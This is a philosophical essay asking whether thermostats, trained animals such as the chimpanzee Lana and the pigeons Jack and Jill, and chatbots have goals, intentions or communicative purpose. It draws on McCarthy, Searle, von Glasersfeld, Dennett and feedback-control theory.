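McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

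He considers such an ascription legitimate when it conveys the same information about a machine as about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He admits that we can understand a thermostat well without it. One advantage of the ascription is that thermostats' "beliefs" vary less than their mechanisms, since different thermostats measure temperature in different ways.

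A fault in McCarthy's own heating system shows how he thought describing machines in mental terms could help. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was too cold. Neither was true. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. The household worked around the problem by shutting everything down until the house cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same, but McCarthy saw no reason to credit it with knowing that its attempt had failed. He wanted a system that would detect such failures, report them and adapt.

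In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle rejects McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He argues that if "that hunk of metal on the wall" had real beliefs, they would have content, be true or false, and could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He adds that if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere, and artificial intelligence could not tell us what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

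McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, denied that his view attributes minds to everything. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only where doing so was the best way to express what somebody knew about it. He thought this was sometimes true of thermostats, but not of telephones or light switches. For example, we can tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", and the child will understand. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to count sets with no members or one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

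McCarthy's reply deals with the telephones, but his criterion is harder to meet than he suggests. If we learn that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, shut the window, or complain if asked, because the belief combines with her other beliefs and desires. Learning that the thermostat "believes" it tells us only that the furnace will come on, so the ascription conveys only a small part of what it conveys about a person.

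Searle's case also has a weakness, because he says openly that he is asserting, not arguing, that thermostats lack beliefs. This gives doubters no reason to accept the claim. He also requires beliefs to have a "direction of fit", and the thermostat comes closer to meeting this requirement than he allows. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Similarly, the sensor reading is supposed to match the room, and when the room differs from the reference value, the controller changes the room, not the reference value. But as with the stuck fuel gauge, the reading can be wrong only because someone designed the device to measure something.

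Bridewell explains Daniel Dennett's view that we usually take a "design stance" toward a toaster, predicting what it will do from what it is for. When a system is too complicated for that, we take the "intentional stance" and describe it in terms of beliefs. A thermostat is simple enough for the design stance, so describing it in terms of beliefs adds little. Dennett nevertheless treated it as a limiting case of a system with beliefs. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, so nothing inside it makes its states about heat in particular. If we add a camera that can spot shivering people, and ways to close the blinds and order fuel, fewer alternative descriptions fit it. He thought that real beliefs don't suddenly appear at any point along the way. This answers the worry that minds would be everywhere, since the thermostat would have next to nothing of what we have. It doesn't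 show that the thermostat's states explain its behaviour in the way that a person's beliefs do.

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske accepted that a metal strip in a thermostat can both carry information about the temperature and switch on the furnace. But the strip switches on the furnace because an engineer who cared about what it indicated connected it that way, so what it indicates does not explain its effect in the way Dretske wanted. For him, a state is a belief only if the system's own learning gave it its role in behaviour because of what it indicates. He didn't count evolution as a substitute for learning, since selection explains why there are animals with a certain wiring, not why a particular animal has it.

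A machine can pass this test, however. Suppose a controller starts with a temperature sensor and a light sensor, neither of which has much effect on the heater. Whenever the people in the room press a button to show that they are comfortable, the controller strengthens the connections it has just used. The temperature sensor will probably come to control the heater, because its readings correlate with people's comfort. The urns that learn to signal pass for a similar reason, though it seems implausible that an urn of balls has beliefs. Dretske's condition identifies something the ordinary thermostat lacks, but it explains why one sensor and not the other controls the heater. It does not give the device a desire of its own, since the people with the button decided what counted as success. Powers would also have to describe the learning differently, because he thought his theory implied that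 reinforcement does not exist.

### Whose goal is 20 degrees?

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics in which he accused its founders of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A thermostat serves the purpose of the people who want to be warm. Jonas argued that an animal's own wants or needs connect its perceiving with its moving, so linking a sensor to a motor is not enough to give a machine a purpose. Searle similarly argued that we say doors and thermostats "know" things because our tools are extensions of our purposes, and we naturally describe them as if the purposes were theirs.

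One reply is that we did not choose our basic goals either. Evolution made us want food and warmth, and our parents taught us to want clean teeth. If a goal that comes from outside a system cannot belong to it, very few of our goals are our own.

Nahas recounts that in 1974 the biologist Ernst Mayr relied on evolution in this way to declare the problem of purpose in biology solved. Mayr argued that organisms are goal-directed because a genetic program controls them, and that natural selection produced the program, so no designer is needed. Nahas objects that such accounts leave out the agent. He thinks a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and that a tool has a function only because it contributes to some agent's goal.

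Nahas's condition is too strict if "originate" means that the agent was the first cause of the goal. It would exclude a woman who brushes her teeth because her parents taught her to. More plausibly, the condition means that the goal has to depend on the agent now. The woman would keep brushing if her parents changed their minds, whereas the thermostat's setting depends on whoever last touched the dial. But if the dial stuck, the setting would no longer depend on anyone, and 20 degrees still wouldn't be the thermostat's own goal.

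Jonas would say that an organism has something at stake and the thermostat doesn't. An organism has to keep taking in material and energy or it will die, while the thermostat loses nothing if the room freezes. We could give it something to lose by installing a battery that fails below 5 degrees, so that it would keep itself running by warming the room. It seems odd that changing a battery could turn a device that serves a purpose into one that has a purpose of its own. Jonas could answer that the thermostat still doesn't rebuild itself from what it takes in, as living things do. He may be right that only living things have purposes, but we can't tell from their self-maintenance which purposes they have, since a hunger striker pursues a purpose of her own that may kill her.

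### Intentionality as regulation

A recent proposal tries to keep Jonas's connection between goals and self-maintenance without restricting goals to living things. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) suggests that a system's activity is about whatever threatens its stability, because the system acts to counter it. Representations may help it to do this, but they come later. The paper sets six conditions:

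- The system maintains its own organisation and does not rely on outside direction.
- Error signals guide what it does.
- It has variables whose stability counts as success for it.
- It applies the same principle in different circumstances, with suitably different responses.
- Learning or adaptation can change how it regulates.
- It has enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets.

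The paper ranks regulators by complexity, with thermostats at the bottom. The homeostat ranks above them. This machine, built by the cybernetician Ross Ashby, changes its own control settings when it cannot regain stability. Systems that use a model to anticipate disturbances rank higher still, and those that also plan and forecast rank highest.

According to the paper, a thermostat falls short because it cannot adapt and lacks both sensitivity to circumstances and a sufficient range of responses. This is only partly right for the proportional controller, which varies its response to suit the circumstances, supplying 18 degrees of warmth one day and 27 the next. But it never learns, and its range of responses is too limited. When it is 30 degrees outside, the formula puts the room at 21, but a heater cannot remove the extra 9 degrees.

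*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* is less clear about what a system gains by meeting all six conditions. It says that it does not identify regulation with intentionality and only describes systems that behave *as if* they were about something. Elsewhere it says that regulation may amount to a minimal form of genuine intentionality. The first claim fits the thesis that purposive language usefully describes feedback devices, but the second goes well beyond it.

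Even the more ambitious claim concerns intentionality, or aboutness, and not intention. The difference matters because a person's regulation of her body temperature plausibly meets all six conditions without being intended. Her body detects departures from about 37 degrees, shivers or sweats as required, and adapts over weeks to a hot climate. The goal is her own in Jonas's sense, because she will die if the regulation fails. But she doesn't intend to keep her blood at 37 degrees, and people's bodies did this long before anyone knew the number. She does act intentionally if she puts on a coat because she is cold. Temperature regulation therefore looks like the counterexample that the identity thesis was vulnerable to. A defender can say that only the loop behind putting on the coat is of the right kind, but the six conditions don't specify what that kind is.

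### What plans add to loops

By McCarthy's criterion, a machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If the dial had been at 10 instead of 20, the room would have settled at 9 on the freezing day, so the heating is deliberate if the reference value is an intention. But to apply the criterion, we first need to know what makes a state an intention.

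Michael Bratman's answer emphasises what an intention does before anyone acts on it. Bridewell reports that Bratman wanted philosophers to pay more attention to future-directed intentions, which commit someone to a later action. Such an intention stores the result of a decision, so the man who decides tonight to walk to the bakery tomorrow does not have to decide again in the morning. If he tells his wife, they can both plan around it.

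A thermostat with a timer can do some of this. It stores tonight's decision to heat the room at six in the morning, and its owner can plan around it. McCarthy's on-off thermostat also has a trace of the stability that Bratman describes. When the room is exactly at the setting, the furnace may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last. Engineers leave a gap between the limits so that the furnace won't keep switching on and off. People stick to their decisions partly for a similar reason, because it would be exhausting to keep reopening them.

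The timer does not make its settings consistent with anything else. If the owner also programs the windows to open at six, the heater will still come on as programmed, and the heat will escape. A man who intends to be at the bakery at nine, and realises that he has also agreed to be at the dentist's then, is under pressure to change one of the plans. We could add a feedback loop that counts the conflicts between stored plans, with zero as its reference value, and revises plans until none remain. Comparing the count with zero would be easy, but recognising that two plans conflict would be much harder, because it requires some representation of what each would bring about.

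Engineers have used belief-desire-intention frameworks to build programs that store plans explicitly. Bridewell warns that these programs may still lack much of what people expect of an intention. If we know a person's plan, we can predict which objects and events will matter to her, but we may not be able to do this for a program.

Acting for a reason is partly a matter of nested loops. The man walks to the bakery because he wants bread in the house. If his wife comes home with a loaf before he leaves, he stays home. In a hierarchy like Powers's, a higher loop compares the bread in the house with the amount he wants, and directs the lower loops to get him to the bakery only while there is too little. This is a success for the theory because it explains why he gives up a goal when it no longer serves another.

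Competing reasons are harder to account for. Suppose two controllers with a gain of 9 share a room, one set to 20 degrees and the other to 10, and both can heat and cool. With 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 270/19, or about 14.2 degrees, which matches neither setting. The first controller supplies 52 degrees of warmth while the second removes 38. Now suppose the man has reason to go to the bakery and also to the station, which is in the opposite direction. He may dither, but then he chooses one rather than walking to a point between them. A higher-level mechanism could switch off one of the loops, and perhaps something like that happens in people. But his decision would then correspond to the switching, not to the correction of an error.

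Intentions can also concern things that a person will never perceive. A woman makes a will so that her grandson will have her house after she dies. A reference signal can specify an end that does not yet exist, as with the burned wallet, but she will never be able to compare this one with the outcome. A control theorist could say that she is controlling a present perception, perhaps the thought that her affairs are in order. But if a lawyer offered to secretly leave the house to someone else and make her forget the conversation, she would refuse, even though she would end up with the same comforting thought, because she wants her grandson to have the house and not just to believe that he will.

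The thermostat has no such preference for the room over the reading, since a candle affects it in the same way as a warm room. A second thermometer on the far wall would help, because another loop could respond when the two readings differed. Someone could still deceive the device with two candles. The woman can be deceived too, but she can understand this and take precautions, such as choosing an honest lawyer. To do the same, the device would need one state for the room's temperature and another for its instruments' readings. McCarthy made part of this point when he noted that, to allow for errors in the thermometer, we would have to ascribe to the thermostat beliefs about the actual temperature.

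People also revise their goals. Nested loops do this at every level except the highest, as when the woman in the heated room moves the dial from 22.2 to 23.3. A fever also revises a reference value by raising the temperature that the body maintains, so the revision does not require an intention. But a loop that revises a reference value needs one of its own, so the highest value stays fixed unless something besides feedback can change it.

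This may be true of people as well. But a student who has worked for years to become a surgeon might watch an operation and realise that she doesn't want that life. She was on course, so a loop tracking her progress had no error to correct. A control theorist could propose that a higher loop was controlling something else, such as how worthwhile her life seemed, and had detected an error there. That could be right, but by Powers's own standard the theorist would have to show that she acts to protect this variable when other things disturb it. If the only evidence for the higher loop is that she changed her mind, the loop doesn't explain why she did.

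## Chimpanzees, pigeons and a keyboard: communication as goal-directed behaviour

In the 1970s some researchers argued that communication requires purpose and that purpose is feedback. A thermostat doesn't communicate, but it uses feedback to correct the temperature of a room. On this view, a communicator uses feedback in the same way to get the desired response from a listener, so a machine with the right feedback loop could communicate in the full sense.

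### The parrot that tells us nothing

*The Development of Language as Purposive Behavior* (Ernst von Glasersfeld, 1976) begins with a parrot that can say a dozen sentences. Von Glasersfeld thinks the parrot differs from us in kind, because whatever it says, it is not telling us anything. If language were just the production of certain sounds, the parrot would differ from us only in having fewer of them. We usually respond to the parrot with "How clever!" A person who got that response to everything she said would be worried. Von Glasersfeld compares her to a driver who turns the steering wheel while the car goes straight on, since each has done something that normally produces a certain result and has not got that result.

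The comparison suggests testing whether an animal is communicating by watching what it does when its signals don't work. Some parrots pass this test. Irene Pepperberg began training a grey parrot called Alex in 1977. If he asked for a banana and someone offered him a nut, he might ask for the banana again or throw the nut. By von Glasersfeld's standard, Alex was telling his trainers something, whereas a parrot that says "hello" to an empty room is not.

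Von Glasersfeld needs purpose to separate communication from mere inference. We infer a fire from smoke and a stampede from a thundering sound, and he thinks "communication" becomes an empty word if it covers such cases. Grice also excluded them, but he required a communicative intention, whereas von Glasersfeld requires only that the sender use the sign to get something done.

Von Glasersfeld's account of purpose builds on one the philosopher Albert Hofstadter published in 1941. Hofstadter held that anything that acts purposefully has an end, a sensitivity to its circumstances and a technique, and that these three always occur together. Von Glasersfeld treats them as the reference value, sensor and effector of a feedback loop. If a woman asks for the salt, the reference value is having the salt, she uses her eyes to check whether it is coming, and asking is her technique.

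Hofstadter could not point to a mechanism for purposive behaviour, so he claimed only to describe it. Von Glasersfeld thinks that feedback devices let us explain it as well. But we have to experiment on a particular animal to find out whether a feedback loop produces its request.

### Loops inside loops

A feedback loop responds to an error, not to a stimulus as such. Von Glasersfeld says this is why food is a poor reward for an animal that has just eaten. But a single loop explains only simple seeking and avoiding, so he adds a hierarchy like Powers's, in which one loop sets the reference value of another, and a memory of which actions have removed which disturbances. An animal built like this can learn, but he thinks it cannot use signs until it can also use a remembered object as a reference value.

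Von Glasersfeld's example is a chimpanzee that fishes for termites. It breaks a twig from a shrub, strips off the leaves, and takes the twig to the termite mound. It may have torn leaves off branches many times before to eat them. Now it tears them off to make the twig more like a tool, although it has no finished tool in front of it to copy. So the chimpanzee must be comparing the twig with something it has stored, which von Glasersfeld calls a representation. The loop that controls the stripping is embedded in a larger loop that controls finding and eating termites, and the inner loop's reference value temporarily guides the chimpanzee's behaviour.

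He thinks a sign is a tool of the same kind. A male animal that is about to charge first raises its head. If it later raises its head just to make an intruder back off, without charging, it is using the movement to get the result the charge would have had. Von Glasersfeld's later essay *The Constructivist View of Communication* describes an elk in Yellowstone Park that raised its head to stop tourists from approaching. He thinks the elk acts on what it learned from earlier encounters, and he does not credit it with a concept of intention.

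Von Glasersfeld also suggests how animals might have come to need such tools. One animal is chasing prey when another arrives and kills it. If they share the meat, the first animal's hunger disappears even though its hunt failed, and it records the other's presence as part of a method that worked. If the other animal keeps the meat, the first records a failure and will avoid or fight its rival in future. Animals that learn to hunt together will at some point have to coordinate, as fishermen in the Trobriand Islands do when they spread one large net from several canoes and have to call out because their hands are busy.

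The weak point in this story is the step from hunting together to using signs, which von Glasersfeld says "will not take long" without explaining how it happens. The learners that drew balls from urns show one way it could happen, but they developed a code without storing a representation of anything and without a loop that corrected a signal while it was failing. So signs can arise without the abilities he thinks they need. He could reply that these learners signal but do not communicate. That reply is consistent, but it makes his thesis partly a proposal about how to use the word "communicate".

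He also requires a language to have signs with conventional meanings and a grammar that gives combinations of signs new meanings. The signs must be symbols, which people can use when the thing is absent and which need not trigger any action. For example, we can discuss tigers without having encountered one and without fleeing. He denies that honeybees' dances are symbolic in this sense, because nobody has observed a bee dance about a place it was not coming from or going to.

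### MacKay and the cough in the library

Von Glasersfeld refers readers to a 1972 chapter by Donald MacKay, who worked on communication and neuroscience at the University of Keele, for a full argument that communication is purposive. MacKay's criterion is that a communicator evaluates the effect of its signal. He returned to the link between evaluation and intention in *Evaluation as an indicator of intention* (1978).

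Suppose two men cough in a library, one because he has a cold and the other because he wants a friend at the next table to look up. The second man watches her, coughs again if she goes on reading, and stops when she raises her head. The coughs might sound identical, and both might make her look up, but only the second man compares what she does with what he wanted her to do.

MacKay's criterion works better as evidence of intention than as a definition of it. A castaway who throws a message in a bottle into the sea surely intends to communicate, even though she will never learn whether anybody read it. But if a sender does check and correct, we have good reason to think it was aiming at something.

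We may still not know what a signaller was aiming at. The man in the library could be checking whether his friend's head moves or whether she has realised that he wants her attention, and he can usually check both with the same glance. Experiments on animals face the same difficulty, because an animal that corrects its signals might be trying to change what its audience does or thinks.

### Lana's requests

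Von Glasersfeld could test his ideas on a young female chimpanzee named Lana. The LANA Project, short for Language Analogue, ran at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta from 1971 to 1977, according to *Ernst von Glasersfeld's Contributions to the LANA Project*. Apes cannot produce many of the sounds of human speech, so the team gave Lana a keyboard on which each key showed an abstract design that stood for a word. Von Glasersfeld invented the language, Yerkish, and avoided pictures so that critics could not say she was just recognising familiar images.

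Lana pressed keys in order, up to seven for one sentence, and ended with a key that served as a full stop. The designs she had chosen lit up in a row above the keyboard. If she typed "please machine give piece of banana", a computer checked the grammar and switched on the banana dispenser. She could also ask it for drinks, music, films or an open window at any hour.

*The Yerkish Language* (Bettoni, 2007) gives figures for September 1974, when Lana's keyboard had 75 keys. She produced 1,577 grammatical strings of six symbols that month. They fell into 125 sentence types, but four types, all requests for food, accounted for 1,288 of the strings, or 82%. Nobody had taught her 76 of the other types, which she used 228 times in total, an average of three times each.

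Bettoni's best evidence that Lana understood what she typed is a single incident. Shelley, a member of the team, appeared outside Lana's transparent cubicle, and Lana typed "please Shelley move behind room". Shelley didn't know what this meant and did nothing. Lana threw up her arms and typed the sentence again. Then Shelley noticed that the dispenser for banana slices had jammed and went round to the other side of the wall to clear it. Lana immediately asked the machine for a piece of banana.

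If that is what happened, Lana's behaviour fits von Glasersfeld's theory very well. She wanted banana, something blocked the usual method, and she turned to a person who could unblock it. Getting Shelley to the dispenser was a feedback loop within the loop for getting food. Her repetition of the request satisfies MacKay's criterion, since she evidently noticed that it had failed.

But it is an anecdote about an animal that typed more than 1,500 six-symbol sentences in a month, and some could have suited the occasion by luck. Von Glasersfeld concluded that nobody could test her understanding with statistics, only by judging whether individual sentences were appropriate. Bettoni adds that repetitive tests bored her until she pressed keys without looking. That is a fair complaint about the tests, but it doesn't rule out statistics. The computer had recorded everything she typed, so researchers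 could have asked someone who didn't know what she had typed on each occasion to match her sentences to the situations, then counted the correct matches.

Claudia Thompson and Russell Church offered a simpler explanation in *An Explanation of the Language of a Chimpanzee* (1980). They argued that Lana had learned to pair symbols with things and to pick a stock sentence to suit the circumstances, which could account for most of what she typed. This explanation fits the 82% of her strings that were requests for food much better than it fits "please Shelley move behind room".

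### What the computer was doing

Lana usually interacted with the computer. In *The Yerkish Language* (1975), von Glasersfeld says that it recorded every key she pressed, checked whether each string was grammatical, and activated the dispensers and projectors in response to certain correct requests. He hoped to make it answer some questions and comment on her mistakes, but it did not yet do either.

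By his own theory, then, the computer did not communicate with Lana. It responded only to grammatical requests, had no reference value that concerned her, and did not check whether she got what she had asked for. When the banana dispenser jammed, Lana, not the computer, tried to do something about it.

Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, finds much the same arrangement in the voice assistants of his day, such as Apple's Siri. The user speaks, and the system processes the words, composes a response and speaks it. He calls this a stimulus-response design and thinks it is one reason people found these assistants of so little use. In a survey he cites, 13% of respondents used theirs daily, while 46% had tried it once and given up.

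Lana asked the computer for banana in the same form of words that she used with people, and it gave her banana even though it could not recognise intentions. So an animal can make requests successfully for years without the kind of intention that Grice described. Lana might have had such intentions toward Shelley, but the success of her requests is not evidence that she did.

### Two chimpanzees and two pigeons

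Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, Duane Rumbaugh and Sally Boysen then had chimpanzees use such symbols with each other. In *Symbolic Communication Between Two Chimpanzees* (1978), they describe how one chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide food, and then named the food on the keyboard while the other looked on. If the second chimpanzee asked for the right food by its symbol, both got some.

Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, replied with two pigeons, Jack and Jill. The birds stood on either side of a transparent partition, each with its own keys. Jack pecked a key marked "what color?". Jill pushed her head through a curtain to look at a hidden light, which was red, green or yellow, and pecked the letter R, G or Y. Jack then pecked a key marked "thank you", which gave Jill grain, and pecked the colour that matched her letter,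 which gave him grain too.

| | Chimpanzees, 1978 | Pigeons, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Things to name | 11 foods | 3 colours |
| Who starts the exchange | The experimenter | The receiver |
| What the receiver does | Asks for the food with the same symbol | Turns the letter into a colour |
| Who controls events | The experimenter | Automatic equipment |
| Roles | Each animal took both | Fixed in the experiment |

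Epstein and his colleagues trained the birds separately for five weeks. Jill learned to name colours and then to look for them behind the curtain, while Jack learned to match letters to colours and to ask for a letter. The first time they worked together, they got both the letter and the colour right on more than half the trials, compared with the 11% expected from random pecking. The birds distracted each other, so the researchers housed them together. After five days, the birds were right more than 90% of the time.

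At 90% accuracy, Jack's choices would carry about 1 bit of information about the hidden colour, out of a maximum of about 1.6, if the three colours were equally common and his mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong ones. When the researchers covered Jill's letters, Jack chose correctly on 30% of 135 trials, about what guessing would give. So the information passed through the letters, not through her movements or noises.

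The paper first describes the exchange as a "sustained and natural conversation" that Jack starts with a spontaneous request, but at the end redescribes it as a chain of habits. Jack pecks "what color?" because that has reliably led to a lit letter, and pecking two more keys when a letter is lit has brought him food. Jill looks behind the curtain because doing so after Jack's key lit up has brought food too. Epstein and colleagues say that a similar account applies to the chimpanzees and to comparable human language.

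### What the pigeons show

The experiment was one of a series. According to *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, Skinner and Epstein also trained pigeons to reproduce chimpanzee performances that other researchers had taken as evidence of insight and self-recognition. They drew on work in computer simulation and wanted a simulation to reproduce all the significant characteristics of the original.

If habit explains the pigeons' behaviour, then two animals can exchange learned symbols accurately without either intending to inform the other. The accuracy of the chimpanzees' exchanges is therefore not enough to show that they meant to tell each other something. But the pigeons don't show that the chimpanzees lacked such intentions, because two animals can produce the same performance in different ways. The pigeon simulation also probably didn't cover everything significant, because the 1978 paper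 also described chimpanzees spontaneously using the symbols to ask each other for food.

Jill's reward did not depend on whether Jack chose the right colour. Jack pecked "thank you" before he chose, and by the time he chose, Jill was already on her way to the grain. She had learned to peck the letters with no other pigeon present, and nothing in the arrangement gave her a reason to care whether Jack understood them. If she was pursuing a goal, it was probably to get grain.

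Epstein (1981), in *Animal Communication*, reports that the birds later learned each other's roles. A different procedure might have given Jill a reason to make sure Jack saw her letter. If the equipment rewarded her only after Jack chose correctly, we could make his side of the chamber too bright for him to see the letter and find out whether she pecks it again. By MacKay's criterion, pecking again would be some evidence of purpose, but the 1980 experiment did not test for this.

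When one pigeon was slow to peck a key, the other often pecked hard at the partition between them, which resembles Lana throwing up her arms. But animals in Skinner's laboratories commonly responded more vigorously, and in more varied ways, when an expected reward failed to arrive, whether or not another animal was there. So impatience with a partner doesn't by itself show that an animal is trying to communicate with it.

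### Half a banana

Later researchers turned the stuck dispenser into a controlled test by making requests fail on purpose, but first they had to show that the animals were making requests at all. A chimpanzee that reaches toward a banana may be signalling to a human or just reaching. Leavens, Hopkins and Thomas (2004), in *Referential Communication by Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, gave 101 chimpanzees one trial in each condition. While the chimpanzee watched, an experimenter put a banana on top of one of two upturned buckets or hid it underneath one. A second experiment varied whether food and an observer were present. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees directed their gestures at an audience and that the gestures referred to the food.

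In *Intentionality as Measured in the Persistence and Elaboration of Communication by Chimpanzees* (2005), Leavens, Jamie Russell and William Hopkins showed 29 chimpanzees a banana and some commercial monkey chow, which chimpanzees like much less. The experimenter then handed over the whole banana, half of it, or the chow. The chimpanzees kept signalling and tried new signals after receiving half the banana or the chow, but not after receiving the whole banana.

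In *Orangutans Modify Their Gestural Signaling According to Their Audience's Comprehension* (2007), Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne describe a similar test on captive orangutans. The experimenter gave the orangutan all of a favourite food, as if she had fully understood it, half of that food, as if she had partly understood, or a less attractive food, as if she had misunderstood. The orangutans kept trying after both kinds of failure. They mostly repeated gestures they had already used when she seemed to have partly understood, but switched to new gestures and avoided those that had failed when she seemed to have misunderstood.

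These results support the feedback theory. If the reference value is a whole banana, an animal controlled by a feedback loop should keep signalling after it receives half a banana, because an error remains, and stop after it receives a whole one. Neither the urn sender nor a frightened animal whose calls only expressed its fear would show this pattern.

A simple rule accounts for the orangutans' choice of gestures, although the simplest feedback loop would not predict it, since a thermostat has only one way to warm a room. An animal that repeats whatever has brought it something good, and changes whatever hasn't, will repeat its gestures after getting half the favourite food and try others after getting the bad food. It doesn't need to judge what the experimenter has understood. Cartmill and Byrne's title mentions the audience's comprehension, but from the orangutan's point of view it was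 the food that varied.

Persistence supports the claim that apes have a goal, and together with the effect of an audience it supports the claim that they pursue it by changing what somebody does. Many researchers consider this enough to call their communication intentional. In *Exorcising Grice's Ghost* (2017), Simon Townsend and colleagues argue that studies of animals have gone wrong by assuming that a voluntary signal requires thoughts about the audience's mind. They set three requirements instead: the signaller has a goal, it directs a voluntary signal at the recipient as a means to that goal, and the recipient's behaviour changes in a way that helps to achieve it. Persistence until the goal is met is evidence for the first requirement, and sensitivity to who is present and attentive is evidence that the signal is directed at someone, as the second requires.

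Jack and Jill clearly meet only the requirement about changed behaviour. Jill pecked the same letters when she was alone, which is evidence against her directing them at Jack. The apes do better on all three. But Townsend and colleagues deliberately set no requirement about what the recipient believes, so meeting all three shows only that an animal communicates on purpose in von Glasersfeld's sense.

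### Orders of intention

In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983), Daniel Dennett proposed a scale for sorting such cases, with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys as his example. Each order on the scale adds one more state of mind to the description. The last column of the table applies the feedback theory to his scale.

| Order | What a monkey that gives the leopard call wants | What its feedback loop would have to register |
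|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing: the call is part of its alarm | Nothing about the other monkey |
| First | The other monkey to run up a tree | Whether the other monkey runs |
| Second | The other monkey to believe there is a leopard | What the other monkey believes |
| Third | The other monkey to believe that the caller wants it to run | What the other monkey takes the caller to want |

Grice's communicative intention is fourth-order, because the speaker wants the audience to recognise that she wants it to believe something. The persistence tests are evidence for first-order intention. An experiment testing for second-order intention has to vary what the audience knows while keeping as much else as possible constant.

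In *Wild Chimpanzees Inform Ignorant Group Members of Danger* (2012), Catherine Crockford, Roman Wittig and colleagues put model vipers on paths used by chimpanzees in a Ugandan forest. A chimpanzee that found the snake was more likely to give alert calls if others nearby had not seen it or heard earlier calls about it. If the calls only expressed fear, they should have depended on the snake and not on what the others knew.

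However, a first-order explanation is still possible. A chimpanzee that doesn't know about a snake tends to walk toward it, while one that knows tends to keep its distance. The caller might want its companion to stay off the path, and call whenever it sees the companion getting too close. This feedback loop on the companion's behaviour would produce more calls to ignorant companions without the caller representing their ignorance.

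An experiment that Crockford and her colleagues reported in 2017 made this explanation harder to defend. Before a chimpanzee came across a model snake, the researchers played it a call from a hidden loudspeaker. This was either an alert call, as if another chimpanzee had already found the danger, or a call that chimpanzees give while resting. The chimpanzees called more after the resting call. They couldn't have been responding to the supposed companion's movements, because it was out of sight. They might still have followed a rule such as "call unless someone has already sounded the alarm", which requires no understanding of belief. But each experiment needs its own rule of this kind, whereas both results can be explained if chimpanzees have some grasp of what others know.

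*Bonobos Point More for Ignorant than Knowledgeable Social Partners* (2025), by Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye, offers more recent evidence for the same conclusion. They tested three bonobos with a human partner who could sometimes see where a treat was hidden and sometimes could not. The bonobos pointed to the hiding place sooner and more often when the partner had not seen it. They could have learned from earlier experience that people who have watched the hiding don't need help. Three animals that had lived closely with people also provide limited evidence about bonobos in general. But neither the partner's presence nor the bonobo's desire for the treat explains the difference, since both were present in each condition.

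### The toy that arrives by accident

None of this shows that an ape wants to be understood, rather than just wanting someone to know where the food or the snake is. We can test for a wish to be understood by separating being understood from getting what one asked for, which usually happen together. Helen Shwe and Ellen Markman did this with two-and-a-half-year-olds in *Young Children's Appreciation of the Mental Impact of Their Communicative Signals* (1997). A child asked for a toy, and the adult sometimes misunderstood but handed over the right toy anyway. The children repeated or clarified their request more when the adult had misunderstood than when the adult had understood, even though they had the toy.

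A feedback loop whose reference value is having the toy cannot explain this, because no error remains once the toy arrives. The children seem to have had a further goal concerning what the adult thought they wanted. The experiment doesn't completely exclude the possibility that they were only correcting a wrong word. But it is the right kind of test, and a similar one could show whether an orangutan would gesture again after getting its favourite food from someone who was visibly reaching for the wrong one.

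The feedback theorist can readily accept the children's behaviour. The children noticed a gap between how the adult had taken their request and how they wanted her to take it, and they acted to close it. That is still a feedback loop, with a different reference value. But nobody can sense another person's understanding directly. As von Glasersfeld says in *The Constructivist View of Communication*, listeners interpret words through their own experience, which the speaker cannot access. The child has only the adult's face, words and movements to go on, much as the orangutan has, and she has to treat them as evidence of what the adult thinks.

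The child needs a state that represents the adult's state of mind, which can differ both from the facts and from what the adult does. Feedback can use such a state once she has it, but von Glasersfeld's loops don't explain how a state comes to be about somebody's mind, so the theory needs an explanation from elsewhere. His account of representation is about twigs, which a chimpanzee can see and compare with its memory of other twigs, whereas no one has a stored sample of another person's belief.

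Moore tries to fill the gap with control theory. He adopts Powers's idea that behaviour is the control of perception, and adds that for agents that communicate, perception is the simulation of behaviour. A listener would work out what a speaker is doing by modelling what might have led her to do the same thing, and a speaker could model the listener in the same way. Moore also accepts that human language depends on people showing that they mean to communicate and on reading each other's minds at several levels. In 2016 he found no clear practical framework for building either ability into a machine.

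## Chatbots: whether text needs an author who intends it

A user asks a chatbot what the capital of Spain is, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". When a geography teacher says these words, she informs her pupils about Spain, her sentence has its literal meaning, and she means that Madrid is the capital. These three things normally occur together, so we have little reason to separate them, but with a chatbot some may be present without the others.

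The chatbot's answer does carry information. A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns to predict how text continues by training on an enormous collection of it. People wrote "Madrid" in that text because Madrid is the capital of Spain. If the Spanish government had moved to Seville long ago, people would have written "Seville", and a model trained on their text would answer differently. So the output depends on which city is the capital, whether or not anything in the chatbot intends to inform the user.

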